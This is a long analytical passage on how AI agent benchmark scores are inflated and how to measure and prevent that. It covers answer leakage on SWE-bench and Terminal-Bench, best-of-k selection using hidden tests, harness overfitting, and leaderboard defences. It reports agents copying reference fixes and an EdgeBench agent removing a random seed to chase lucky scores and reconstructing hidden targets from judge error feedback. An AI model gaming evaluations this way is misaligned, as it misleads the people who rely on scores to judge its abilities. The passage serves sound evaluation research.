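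The 26.1% is a fair count of successes without any sign of cheating, but a poor estimate of what the models could have done without access, because it counts every challenge on which they cheated as a failure. Dreadnode's other runs suggest that the models could have solved some of those challenges without cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 had 8 clean passes under the baseline prompt and 20 when instructed not to look for the solution. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance alone can move a model's result by about four challenges, so chance is unlikely to explain a difference of twelve.

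With such instructions, the models' average clean pass rate was 34% to 36%. If that is roughly what the models can do unaided, the baseline score was inflated by 6 or 7 points rather than 15. This estimate is rough because a new instruction may also change how a model approaches the task.

Cursor closed the leaks and ran the benchmark again. It replaced each repository's history with a single starting commit and blocked network access except to a list of sites for downloading packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Jain concedes that the company therefore does not consider Composer's original score reliable.

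Dreadnode's method would have given Opus 4.8 a much lower score than the 73.0% from the rerun. If 63% of its successes had retrieved the fix, only 37% of 87.1%, or 32.2%, would have remained. Opus 4.8 evidently managed to write most of those fixes itself when it had to.

### Why the rate of access is not the inflation

IQuest-Coder-V1, a family of open-weight coding models, shows the same difference on SWE-bench Verified. Its developer, IQuestLab, first reported a score of 81.4%. Readers of the published trajectories then found that the agent had been using the repository's later commits, and it had reportedly copied the answer from them in 24.4% of the runs.

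Subtracting all the runs that had reportedly copied the answer, almost a quarter of the total, would leave a score of 57.0%. IQuestLab instead reran the model in SWE-bench's official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%, only 5.2 points below the original. According to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a review of the model, the original evaluation had used outdated containers that exposed later commits.

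The reason is easiest to see with round numbers. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, reads the answer on 40 of them and passes all 40. It also passes 45 of the other 60, so its score is 85%. Now the evaluator closes the leak:

- The 60 runs that never used the answer are unaffected, and 45 of them still pass.
- Of the 40 runs that used it, suppose 30 succeed anyway, because the agent was able to do those tasks.
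- The remaining 10 fail.

The new score is 75%, so inflation was 10 points. Only runs that used the answer and needed it contribute to the difference.

In general, let *r* be the share of runs that read the answer, *f* the share of those runs that would otherwise have failed, and *u* the pass rate of the runs that did not read it. If every run that reads the answer passes, then

score with the leak = (1 − *r*)*u* + *r*

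score without the leak = (1 − *r*)*u* + *r*(1 − *f*)

inflation = *r* × *f*

In the example, *r* is 0.40 and *f* is 0.25, so their product is 0.10. Counting those passes as failures amounts to setting *f* to 1, which assumes the agent could have done none of those tasks on its own. Leaving the score unchanged amounts to setting *f* to 0. If some runs read the answer and still fail, *r* should exclude them, since a failed run adds nothing to the score.

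An audit of trajectories can estimate *r* but not *f*, because a trajectory records what the agent did with the answer available, not what it would have done otherwise. Estimating *f* requires a second run, which was done in three cases. The first figure in the IQuest row assumes that every run that copied the answer passed.

| Agent and benchmark | Runs that used the answer and passed (*r*) | Points lost after closing the leak | Implied *f* |
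|---|---|---|---|
| IQuest-Coder-V1, SWE-bench Verified | 24.4% | 5.2 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, SWE-Bench Pro | 54.9% | 14.1 | 26% |
| Unnamed frontier model, SWE-Bench Pro | 48.0% | 15.6 | 32% |

The figures in the last row come from the revision of SWE-Bench Pro. Dan and colleagues report that a frontier model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks and failed the other 114. The percentages are correct only if the model attempted all 731 public tasks.

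The 32% is probably somewhat too high, because the comparison includes only tasks that the model had already solved. Agents' results vary between runs, so the model would have failed some of those tasks on a second attempt even with GitHub open. New successes on tasks it had failed the first time could not offset those failures.

Comparing all tasks avoids this bias. SWE-Bench Pro Verified, another team's repair of the benchmark, blocks code-hosting sites, hides test files and refines 102 tasks. Dan and colleagues report that closing the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. Losing access to an answer should not help an agent, so the 15 gains are probably due to chance, which presumably caused about as many of the losses. This makes the net loss of 171 a better measure of the leak than the 186 lost passes. If the comparison covered all 731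 tasks, the net loss is about 23 percentage points.

In the IQuest and Opus 4.8 cases, *f* is close to the agent's overall failure rate after the leak was closed, which was 24% for IQuest-Coder-V1 and 27% for Opus 4.8. This is consistent with the agents looking up answers about as often on tasks they could do as on tasks they could not. However, two cases are too few to rely on. If an agent looked for the answer only when it was stuck, its *f* would be near 1, and counting its passes as failures would be about right.

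The same rate of access can also inflate a weaker agent's score much more. Suppose two agents each copy the answer in 24.4% of their runs, regardless of difficulty. An agent that fails 24% of tasks unaided would gain about 6 percentage points, while one that fails 70% would gain about 17. A leak can therefore narrow the gap between the scores of a good agent and a poor one, even if both use it equally often.

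### What can go wrong with a rerun

Rerunning the benchmark with the leak closed gives a better estimate of inflation, but the two runs may differ in other ways. Cursor's stricter setup removed the repository's earlier history as well as the later part, and blocked documentation as well as solutions. A human engineer would normally have the earlier history and the documentation, so some of the 14.1 points that Opus 4.8 lost could reflect the loss of legitimate help.

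Cursor's results for an older model suggest that this effect is small. Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point on SWE-Bench Pro under the same restrictions. If the agent had badly needed old commits or online documentation, its score should have fallen further. The comparison isn't conclusive, because Opus 4.8 may make better use of such material than Opus 4.6.

IQuestLab's correction has a similar weakness. The official environment may have differed from the outdated containers in other ways, and two runs of the same agent on 500 tasks can easily differ by about a point by chance. The 5.2 points are a reasonable estimate of the leak's effect, but the estimate is not precise to a tenth of a point.

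Memorised answers cause an error in the opposite direction. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that blocking the network stops an agent from retrieving a fix during the run but not from remembering one. An agent that copied a fix from the web in the first run may recall it in the second and pass again. In that case, the measured *f* is smaller than it would be on new bugs.

Despite these problems, a rerun is preferable when the evaluator wants to know what an agent can do. It isn't always possible, since the maintainers of a public leaderboard may have only the trajectories that a team submitted. They may also want to give a zero as a penalty, as in ForgeCode's case. But an evaluator who gives zeros when judging how dangerous a model's hacking skills are would underestimate them. Under that scoring, Opus 4.8 would get credit for 8 of Dreadnode's 23 challenges, when it could solve 20 without any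 sign of cheating.

Counting flagged passes as failures does not guarantee a low estimate either, because audits miss cases and every missed case still counts as a success. In a check against 53 hand-labelled Frontier Science runs, Shao and colleagues' detector missed nine of the 38 in which the agent had transcribed its source.

### When looking things up is part of the skill

Under Dreadnode's baseline prompt, the agents had search tools and no instruction against using them to find a solution, so it is debatable whether they cheated. Software engineers routinely look things up, and an agent that refused to do so would be a worse engineer.

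Copying a solution inflates the score whatever the motive, as it does when developers supply the answers. A SWE-bench score is supposed to indicate how well an agent would fix bugs that nobody has fixed yet. An engineer with such a bug can read the documentation, study the project's earlier commits and see how other projects handled similar problems. As CAISI points out, the engineer cannot look ahead and copy someone else's solution. An agent that copies a solution during the benchmark is using a method that would be unavailable in the work the score is meant to predict.

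Whether a pass is clean therefore depends on what the agent looked up, not on whether it used the web. Kouremetis and colleagues drew the line roughly this way. An agent could research a general attack on a type of encryption, or read a tool's documentation, and still earn a clean pass, but not if it searched for the write-up of the particular challenge. Some searches will fall in between, such as one for an error message that happens to bring up the original bug report with the fix attached. An answer found this way affects the score just as much as one the agent searched for deliberately.

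Finding an existing fix can also be the right thing to do. Suppose a company runs an old version of a library with a bug that the library's maintainers have since repaired. An agent should find their fix and adapt it, because writing its own from scratch would waste time and might introduce new errors. A benchmark of that job should give the agent access to the web and the repository's later history. Jain likewise allows that broad access may be part of the task when an evaluation tests how well agents use the surroundings of a real codebase. In such cases, the evaluator should decide on the access beforehand and report it with the score.

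Cursor prefers to build its own benchmark, CursorBench, from private repositories. Agents can then use their tools as they would in real work, with less risk of finding the answers. However, outsiders cannot inspect the tasks, and Cursor has a commercial interest in the results.

How much credit an agent deserves for finding published fixes also depends on how often they exist. If one in ten of a team's bugs already has a published fix, an agent that is good at finding fixes will save the team work on those bugs. A benchmark in which every bug has a published fix credits the agent as if this skill would help with all of the team's bugs.

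## How pass or fail results leak information without showing the tests

A developer who knows which attempts passed can inflate a benchmark score without seeing the tests. For example, the developer can have an agent attempt each task several times and submit an attempt that passed, or run several versions of a harness on the whole benchmark and report the one with the highest score.

### Choosing the best of several attempts at a task

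An agent that solves a task on one run may fail it on the next. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If an agent has probability *p* = 0.5 of solving a task on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 97%. To benefit from this, someone has to tell a successful attempt from a failed one. A developer with the benchmark's tests can tell without error which attempts the benchmark will count as successful. Someone who uses the agent on a new bug has no hidden tests and must rely on the agent's judgement or their own.

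Wang and colleagues measured the difference in their study of harness optimisers. They ran three models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, the repaired version of the benchmark, using the bare harness Lin and colleagues had started from. Each model made five independent attempts per task. In one condition, the model compared its attempts and chose one. In the other, the experimenters chose using the tests, submitting any attempt that passed.

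| Model | One attempt | Best of five, model chooses | One attempt (separate runs) | Best of five, chosen with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.9 | 74.7 | 69.9 | 84.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3 | 79.2 | 75.9 | 87.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 59.4 | 62.9 | 56.9 | 74.1 |
| Average | 68.2 | 72.3 | 67.6 | 82.0 |

The average rose by 4.1 points when the models chose among the attempts and by 14.4 points when the experimenters used the tests to choose. The models, harness and number of attempts were the same, so almost all of the extra 10 points came from knowing which attempts had passed. Those 10 points inflate any score that is supposed to describe an agent working without hidden tests.

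Wang and colleagues list the 82.0 under pass@1, the usual name for a single-attempt score, because their procedure submits one attempt per task. But a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passes, which is the definition of pass@5, and they list the same figure under that label. Comparing the 82.0 with another agent's ordinary pass@1 would therefore give one agent five chances per task and the other only one.

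Extra attempts help little without a good way to choose among them. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of attempts for Opus 4.6 from five to ten, the score rose from 84.8 to 88.7 if test results were used to choose the submission, because the larger pool contained more successes. When the model chose the submission itself, the score went from 74.7 to 73.6, a change small enough to be chance.

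Better checking can close part of the gap. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 445 recorded attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1, five per task, released with *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a method in which a language model scores attempts. All five attempts passed on 50 tasks and none passed on 3, so the choice of attempt mattered only on the other 36. Perfect selection would have solved 86 tasks. A model that scored the written records picked a passing attempt on 74, and the strongest published version of that method did so on about 78.

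Sun and colleagues' own system reached 80. It derives a list of requirements from the task's instructions, without seeing what the agent said about its work, and then runs checks in a reconstruction of the agent's final container. It has no access to the benchmark's tests. This score may be slightly too high, because the system can tie several attempts for first place, and Sun and colleagues gave credit if any of them had passed. Even so, using the tests to choose among attempts would have added 6 tasks, or almost 7 points.

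Using the hidden tests to choose among solutions also magnifies any weakness in the tests. Suppose a wrong solution has a 5% chance of passing a weak test suite. If an agent produces five independent wrong solutions and the developer submits any one that passes, the chance of a false success is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. The grader can't catch the mistake because it runs the same tests.

The practice can be legitimate. A team that wants an agent to make an existing test suite pass can run the suite on five attempts and keep one that works, so 82.0 is the relevant figure for that team. It is also fair to report pass@5 if it is labeled as pass@5.

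Pass or fail results can guide an agent's revisions as well as select among its attempts. In another condition, Wang and colleagues told the agent whether its previous attempt had passed, then had it revise that attempt. At least one of five attempts succeeded on 87.1% of tasks, compared with 82.0% for independent attempts. Some of the 5-point gain may come from having a record of the earlier attempt rather than its result. There is no matching pass@5 figure for revision without results, so the two effects can't be separated.

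### Choosing the best of several harnesses

Suppose a developer writes ten harnesses that are all equally good, each with a true pass rate of 70%, and runs each one once on 89 tasks. If every task were an independent draw, the standard deviation of a score would be

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 89) = 0.049, or 4.9 points

The ten scores scatter around 70%. On average, the largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and 1.54 × 4.9 is about 7.5 points. The highest-scoring harness is therefore expected to score about 77.5%, even though it is no better than the other nine. The expected gain over 70% is 2.7 points with two harnesses and 10.9 with fifty.

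The 7.5 points are an upper bound. The formula assumes each harness runs on its own random sample of tasks, but all ten run on the same 89. If many of those tasks happen to be easy, all ten scores rise together. With the tasks fixed, only run-to-run variation can put one of ten identical harnesses ahead, and a task that always passes or always fails adds none.

In the recorded attempts that Sun and colleagues used, 53 tasks had the same result on every attempt and the other 36 had mixed results. If the 53 never varied and each of the 36 were a coin toss, the standard deviation would be 3 tasks, or 3.4 points, and the expected excess of the best of ten would fall to 5.2 points.

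*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured run-to-run variation by testing twelve combinations of model, harness and sampling setting ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of each combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the sampling temperature to 0, which in theory makes a model deterministic, did not remove the variation.

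In one combination, the model Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, where the binomial formula gives 2.2. In another, Qwen3-32B averaged 22.3% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, where the formula gives 1.9. If the same ratios of observed to predicted standard deviation held on 89 tasks, the best of ten identical harnesses would score roughly 4 to 7 points too high. The ratios are approximate because ten runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely.

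Rerunning the winning harness removes the luck of its first run but not all of the selection bias. Two harnesses may be equally good on tasks in general while one happens to suit these 89 better, and that advantage will reappear in every rerun on them. When Wang and colleagues used results to choose a harness and then tested it on tasks kept out of the search, the average gain was zero.

An agent can also exploit selection deliberately. While ByteDance was developing *EdgeBench*, an agent wrote a program to play NetHack, a dungeon game with many random events. The program used a fixed random seed, a number that makes a random process repeat exactly. The agent removed the seed after recognising that more variable results would improve its chance of one very high score. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its mean was 484. Some of that gap may reflect better play in later versions,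 but a benchmark that keeps the best score also rewards lucky runs.

In another task, the agent had to train a simulated two-legged robot to walk. The judge scored it on a single episode with the same seed every time, so a lucky result could be repeated. One controller scored 301.5 on that episode but averaged about 12 over 100 others. The developers responded by scoring such tasks on several hidden seeds.

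### When each version depends on the last score

The calculation for ten harnesses assumes that the developer writes all of them before seeing any scores. In practice, a developer changes the harness, looks at the score and decides what to change next. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse of a test set, and it can produce much larger errors than choosing from a fixed list.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrated this with an attack that needs only total scores. They considered competitions like those on the website Kaggle, where teams submit predictions for a set of hidden labels and see their scores on a public leaderboard. If every label is 0 or 1, a participant can proceed as follows:

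1. Submit many lists of random labels.
2. Keep the lists that score above 50%, which by luck agree with slightly more than half of the hidden labels.
3. For each item, take a majority vote among the lists kept.

Each list contains only a little information about the hidden labels, but the vote adds it up across lists. With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 random submissions, the final list should get about 61% of the labels right. On any other data it would get 50%, because the participant has learned nothing about the subject of the competition.

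The error from choosing among *k* fixed candidates on *n* items generally grows roughly as √(log *k* / *n*), while the error from this attack grows as √(*k* / *n*). An agent developer who sees results task by task can do something similar with less effort by trying several prompts, noting which one passed each task, and building a harness that recognises each task and uses the prompt that passed it.

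Two algorithms from 2015 limit this kind of leakage by restricting what the developer gets back.

**The reusable holdout.** Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a procedure called Thresholdout. The developer has full access to a training set but can reach the holdout set, the data reserved for checking, only through the procedure:

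1. The developer proposes a candidate, such as a new predictor.
2. Thresholdout compares the candidate's average score on the training set with its average on the holdout set.
3. If the difference is below a slightly randomised threshold, the developer gets back the training score, which was already known. The only news is that the two roughly agree.
4. If the difference is larger, the developer gets the holdout score with random noise added, and Thresholdout deducts one unit from a fixed budget.
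5. Once the budget is empty, Thresholdout stops answering.

Every answer is guaranteed, with high probability, to lie within a chosen tolerance of the true value until the budget runs out, however the developer picks the candidates. The number of candidates can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, but the number that overfit the training set must grow more slowly than the square of that size.

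Dwork and colleagues tested the procedure on random data, where no predictor could have a true accuracy above 50%. An analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples selected 500 variables that seemed to correlate with the labels in both sets, then built a predictor from them. When the analyst used an ordinary holdout set for both the selection and the final check, the measured accuracy was above 63%. When the analyst accessed the holdout set only through Thresholdout, the predictor no longer overfitted, although the reported accuracy could be off by up to the threshold of 4 points. The analyst still found a good predictor when 20 of the variables carried information about the labels.

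The main obstacle to using Thresholdout on agent benchmarks is their small size. To check ten harnesses to within 10 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of one overfitted candidate, a developer would need a holdout set of about a million tasks, by the formula in Dwork and colleagues' proof. They did not intend the proof's settings for direct use, and their own experiment used looser ones. On 89 tasks, Thresholdout might still reduce overfitting, but the developer could not tell from the proof by how much. The theory also assumes that the holdout items are independent draws from one population, which is doubtful for tasks that benchmark authors pick by hand.

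**The Ladder**, a simpler algorithm by Blum and Hardt, shows a participant a new score only if it beats their previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the previous best, so the participant doesn't learn about small random improvements and can't build on them. In the version they recommend for practical use, the margin depends on how much the new submission's results differ, item by item, from those of the previous best.

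Suppose the best harness so far solved 62 of 89 tasks, or 69.7%, and a new one gets a different result on 21 tasks. The required margin is √21, or about 4.6 tasks. The developer sees 69.7% again if the new harness solves 65 tasks, but 75.3% if it solves 67.

The Ladder guarantees that the best score on the board stays close to the true performance of the best submission so far. With a suitable fixed margin, the error is at most on the order of (log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3), however the participant uses the earlier scores. This bound grows very slowly with the number of submissions *k*. In Blum and Hardt's simulation of the majority-vote attack with 4,000 labels, the ordinary leaderboard's error grew as submissions accumulated, while the Ladder's stayed small. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own method.

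The guarantee is again weak for a small benchmark. With ten submissions on 89 tasks, the bound allows an error of more than 60 points whatever the margin. The Ladder also cannot remove ordinary selection luck, because Blum and Hardt proved that no leaderboard can avoid an error on the order of √(log *k* / *n*), even when the participant fixes all the candidates in advance. A participant with several accounts can also collect more information than the rule allows for a single account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

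Both algorithms need a gatekeeper to hold the test data, but SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench publish their tests, so developers can score their own agents as often as they like. A developer could still follow the Ladder's rule voluntarily, and Blum and Hardt suggest that many analysts in effect already do. Analysts who use the test set only to check whether a new version clearly beats the old one learn little about the test data, which may be why reusing a test set sometimes does less damage than theory allows.

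### How detailed feedback reveals the answers

The form of a result determines how many different results are possible, which limits how many bits of information a single run can reveal. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

| What the developer sees after a run on 89 tasks | Most that one run can reveal |
|---|---|
| Only whether the score beat the previous best | 1 bit |
| Total number of tasks passed | 6.5 bits |
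| Pass or fail on each task | 89 bits |
| An error on each task, with 1,000 possible values | About 890 bits |

Most runs reveal less than the maximum because a developer can predict many of the results. Even so, the last row is far more dangerous than the others, because an error measures how far an output is from the hidden answer.

Suppose the hidden answer is 7.3 and the judge returns the absolute error of each guess. An agent guesses 5 and receives an error of 2.3, so the answer must be 2.7 or 7.3. It then guesses 6 and receives an error of 1.3, so the answer must be 4.7 or 7.3. Only 7.3 fits both errors. If the errors are exact, two different guesses are always enough to find one number, and an agent that submits guesses for a thousand cases at once can solve them all in two submissions. If the judge had returned only "wrong" each time, the agent would have learned almost nothing except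 that the answer is neither 5 nor 6.

The EdgeBench agent reconstructed hidden answers from its errors on a task about predicting fluid flow behind a cylinder. It needed more than 400 submissions rather than two, perhaps because each error combined many hidden values. The agent then submitted a lookup table of the reconstructed targets, which would be useless for a new flow, and scored 1.000. The best submission that modelled the physics scored 0.165.

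EdgeBench runs the agent and the judge in separate containers, keeps the hidden targets in the judge's container, and copies only the agent's submitted work across. This isolation worked as designed, but the judge's feedback leaked information about the targets.

EdgeBench's developers found these problems while building and stress-testing the tasks, before the official evaluation, and they revised or removed the affected tasks. They also made several general changes:

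- The judge gives less detail, or combines results across cases, where individual errors could reveal a target.
- Agents have a limited number of submissions and must wait between them.
- Tasks with random outcomes use a hidden set of seeds.

Combining test results reduces how much each submission reveals about the hidden tests, and limiting the number of submissions reduces how much they reveal in total. A program that writes skills can work under a similar limit. Waiting periods between submissions make a search that needs hundreds of them impractical in a 12-hour run, although each submission still reveals just as much.

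These measures have a drawback in a benchmark meant to test how well agents learn from feedback. An agent that sees only a total score has more trouble reconstructing the answers, but also more trouble finding the weak part of an honest solution. EdgeBench therefore still returns feedback during the run, and it acknowledges that its controls do not stop every adaptive attack. For its own measurements, it also scores snapshots of the work at regular intervals and hides the results from the agent, so these scores leak no information regardless of how many are taken.

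### Self-correction and the decision to stop

A simpler form of this problem appeared before agent benchmarks became common. In 2023, several papers reported that language models could improve their answers by reviewing and revising them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some of these experiments used the true answer to decide when to stop, so the model tried again only if its first answer was wrong.

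Under that rule, revision can never make a right answer wrong, so the score cannot fall. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiments with and without the true labels, allowing up to two rounds of revision. The figures below are for GPT-3.5.

| Benchmark | First answer | Revised, stopping at the true answer | Revised twice, model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
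| CommonSenseQA (multiple choice) | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |

Most of the gain on CommonSenseQA can come from random guessing, provided the model stops once its answer is marked correct. Each question has five options. If a model answered 75.8% of questions correctly at first and then guessed among the options it had not yet tried, two more guesses would fix half of its errors and raise the score to 87.9%.

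Without the labels, every model that Huang and colleagues tested got worse on both benchmarks. The models could not reliably tell which of their answers were wrong, and they often replaced right ones. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey, found no earlier work in which a model corrected itself successfully on general tasks using only feedback it was prompted to give itself. It did find successes where models had reliable outside feedback or large-scale training in self-correction.

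Newer results are more favourable, at least for some tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models revised their own answers without labels or outside help. The gains were largest on satisfiability problems, in which a model must find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. Revision removed about two thirds of the initial errors on these problems on average, and no model changed a correct answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of them. On harder reasoning and knowledge questions, this figure reached 13%.

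*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) compared 29 open-weight models on three benchmarks and found that revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and benchmark. On 3,270 yes-or-no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B repaired 122 wrong answers and spoiled 159 right ones, which lowered its accuracy by 1.1 points. If the experiment had used the true labels to leave right answers unchanged, the 122 repairs alone would have raised accuracy by 3.7 points.

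The labels would have mattered much less for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. The model corrected 381 wrong answers and changed 44 correct answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy rose by 25.5 points without labels and would have risen by 28.9 with them. Huang and colleagues' general conclusion about self-correction no longer holds, but their objection to the stopping rule still does.

Agents show the same pattern on Terminal-Bench. Wang and colleagues had agents revise their work four times without test results and submit the last version. The average score rose only from 68.2 to 69.3, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3 to 73.0. An agent that can't tell whether it has finished may break a correct solution by continuing to change it.

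## How much of the gain survives on unseen tasks

Developers have mostly improved harnesses by hand, running the agent, reading its failures, changing something and running it again. Programs now do the same over many rounds with little supervision. Such a program can raise its score on the search set either by finding improvements that also help on other tasks or by collecting fixes that work only on those in the set.

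### How a program improves a harness

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, use a simple version of the loop:

1. A script runs the agent with the current harness on the search set.
2. It saves the harness code, the scores and the full trajectories in a folder, next to those of all earlier versions.
3. The optimiser, which is itself a coding agent (Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6), looks through the folder for the causes of failures and writes new versions of the harness.
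4. The script checks that each new version loads correctly, runs it on the search set, and starts the next round.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, the experimenters keep a version that did best on the search set.

A typical run tried about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds. Programs that improve skills follow similar steps but mostly rewrite instructions instead of code, and some choose the winner on a separate validation set.

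A harness's score depends heavily on what the optimiser can read. On a text-classification problem, the median harness got 34.6% of the search set right when the optimiser saw only code and scores, and 50.0% when it could also read the trajectories. Unlike a score, a trajectory shows why an attempt failed. It also contains the task's filenames, data and error messages, so the optimiser can write a fix that works only on that task.

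### Searching and scoring on the same 89 tasks

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Lee and colleagues ran the search on all 89 tasks and scored the winning harness on the same tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, the winning harness solved 76.4% of them, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, a hand-built harness that was one of the search's two starting points. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 37.6% and 33.7%.

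They state this openly and defend it. They treat the benchmark as a discovery problem, where the goal is to find a configuration that does well on a hard public test, and point out that other teams already tune their harnesses to Terminal-Bench and write about it. They also argue that the benchmark is so small and expensive to run that setting tasks aside would seriously weaken the search.

Lee and colleagues checked for overfitting by reading the evolved harnesses and searching them automatically for task-specific text. These checks could still miss a general-sounding rule that happens to suit one test. They add that special cases are easier to spot in code than in a model's weights, and that coding models tend to write coherent procedures. The search history gives them some support. Two early versions combined structural fixes with prompt changes, and both scored worse. The optimiser then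 separated the two kinds of change and eventually produced the run's best version by making a cautious addition to the existing harness.

Even if the harness contains nothing task-specific, the score is hard to interpret. The lead over Terminus-KIRA with Opus 4.6 is 1.7 points, or one and a half tasks, which selection luck alone could easily produce.

Lee and colleagues kept the test data separate in their other experiments, and the gains carried over. Their text-classification harness scored 48.6% on test examples, against 40.9% for the best hand-designed competitor. It also led by 73.1% to 70.2% on nine datasets not used in the search. In mathematics, they used 250 olympiad problems to search for a better way to retrieve worked examples. On 200 new problems, the retrieval method they found raised the average score of five models from 34.1% to 38.8%, although a standard keyword search reached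 37.5%. Their search can therefore find harnesses that work on new tasks, but it is unknown whether the Terminal-Bench harness does.

### A held-out test on Terminal-Bench

Wang and colleagues split the repaired Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 search tasks, 10 validation tasks and 34 held-out test tasks. They ran Lin and colleagues' optimiser on the search tasks, with retrieval off and access to those tasks' test results. They then chose one harness per model by validation score and compared it with the bare starting harness on the 34 test tasks. The table compares the results with those of their earlier experiment, which used all 89 tasks for both search and scoring.

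| Model | Same 89 tasks, before and after | 34 held-out tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.9 → 73.0 | 63.3 → 64.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.9 → 78.6 | 72.1 → 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56.9 → 57.4 | 54.4 → 53.0 |
| Average | 67.6 → 69.7 | 63.2 → 63.2 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the revisions encode task-specific shortcuts and that the method appears prone to severe overfitting, but the results support only a weaker conclusion. The average gain on the search tasks themselves was only 2.1 points, so there was little to lose. The held-out changes for Opus and GPT-5.4 mini each amount to roughly one attempt out of 68. If results on these tasks vary between runs as much as they did in the recorded attempts that Sun and colleagues used, chance alone gives the average change a standard error of about 3 points, so the experiment could not have detected a true gain of 2 points.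 The split also left the optimiser with about half as many tasks to learn from, which Lee and colleagues wanted to avoid.

Wang and colleagues offer other explanations. Current models may not be good enough to revise a whole harness, or their developers may already have trained them for this kind of benchmark. Agents already solve most of the tasks, and the remaining failures may come from the model instead of the harness. Terminal-Bench scores may also depend little on the harness, since a shell tool and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks a model can solve at all.

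Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of the same kind in *VERSE*. They rebuilt four published optimisers, including Meta-Harness and Lin and colleagues' system, and let each one learn from 104 tasks of the first Terminal-Bench, which shares no tasks with Terminal-Bench 2. They repeated every search three times and tested the chosen harnesses on all 89 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks. The starting harness solved 37.1% of them, and the four optimisers' harnesses averaged between 37.0% and 37.8%.

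High scores can't explain this result, because the small model in these runs failed most of the tasks. The result could still be explained by a benchmark whose scores depend little on the harness. However, Wang, Ge and colleagues' own optimiser reached 40.6% under the same conditions, so a better search could have gained at least a few points.

### Games, where the harness should fit the task

A harness fitted to one task is a problem only if someone wants to use it on others. Wang and colleagues also tested long games, where the aim is to do as well as possible on the game at hand. They compared an agent that kept refining its play with a fixed harness to one that could also rewrite its harness as it played, giving both the same budget.

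ARC-AGI-3 consists of games whose rules the agent must discover by playing, and scores an agent by how few actions it needs compared with people. On its 25 public games, letting the agents rewrite the harness raised Claude Opus 4.8's average score from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2. When the agents could revise only their memory, they reached 59.3 and 25.9, so much of the gain came from the skills and tools they wrote. One such tool compared successive frames of the game. GPT-5.6 Terra's score on one game rose from 11.8 to 100.

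The gains on five EdgeBench games were smaller. Over 12 hours, Opus 4.8 improved from 48.3 to 54.7 and GPT-5.4 from 45.9 to 49.8. These are the highest scores from each run. Using them favours lucky runs, but it does so for both methods.

Wang and colleagues never moved a harness from one game to another, so their results don't measure transfer. They didn't need to test it, because any player would receive the game's feedback as part of the task. The results do show that current models can improve a harness when there is much to gain and the feedback is detailed, so the flat Terminal-Bench result is less likely to be due only to weak models.

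### How much of their gain skills keep

*Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* covers more methods and benchmarks than the harness experiments. It compares six methods of producing a skill on six benchmarks, which gives 36 final skills. Five of the methods revise a skill for up to 20 rounds, and in the sixth the model writes a skill once without revising it. All six methods use Qwen3-Coder-480B and the same split into search, validation and test tasks. The test tasks stayed locked until each method had chosen its final skill.

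The study measures each skill against the same agent with no skill:

training gain = score with the skill − score without it, on the search tasks

test gain = score with the skill − score without it, on the test tasks

retention = test gain − training gain

A skill with a retention of zero or more has kept its whole gain. In the earlier worked example, scores rose by 18 points on the benchmark and 6 on new tasks, so retention is −12, which is the inflation of 12 points with the sign reversed.

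Of the 36 skills, 21 improved the score on the search tasks. Five of those kept the whole gain on the test tasks, 13 kept part of it and 3 kept none. Retention ranged from +3.4 to −15.0 points. With ten of the 36 skills, the agent scored lower on the test tasks than it did with no skill.

Averages computed from the study's scores show how much the losses depend on the benchmark. They cover only the 21 skills with a training gain.

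| Benchmark | Skills | Average training gain | Average test gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench (editing spreadsheets) | 6 | 13.8 | 4.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 6 | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| HealthBench (clinicians' questions) | 6 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
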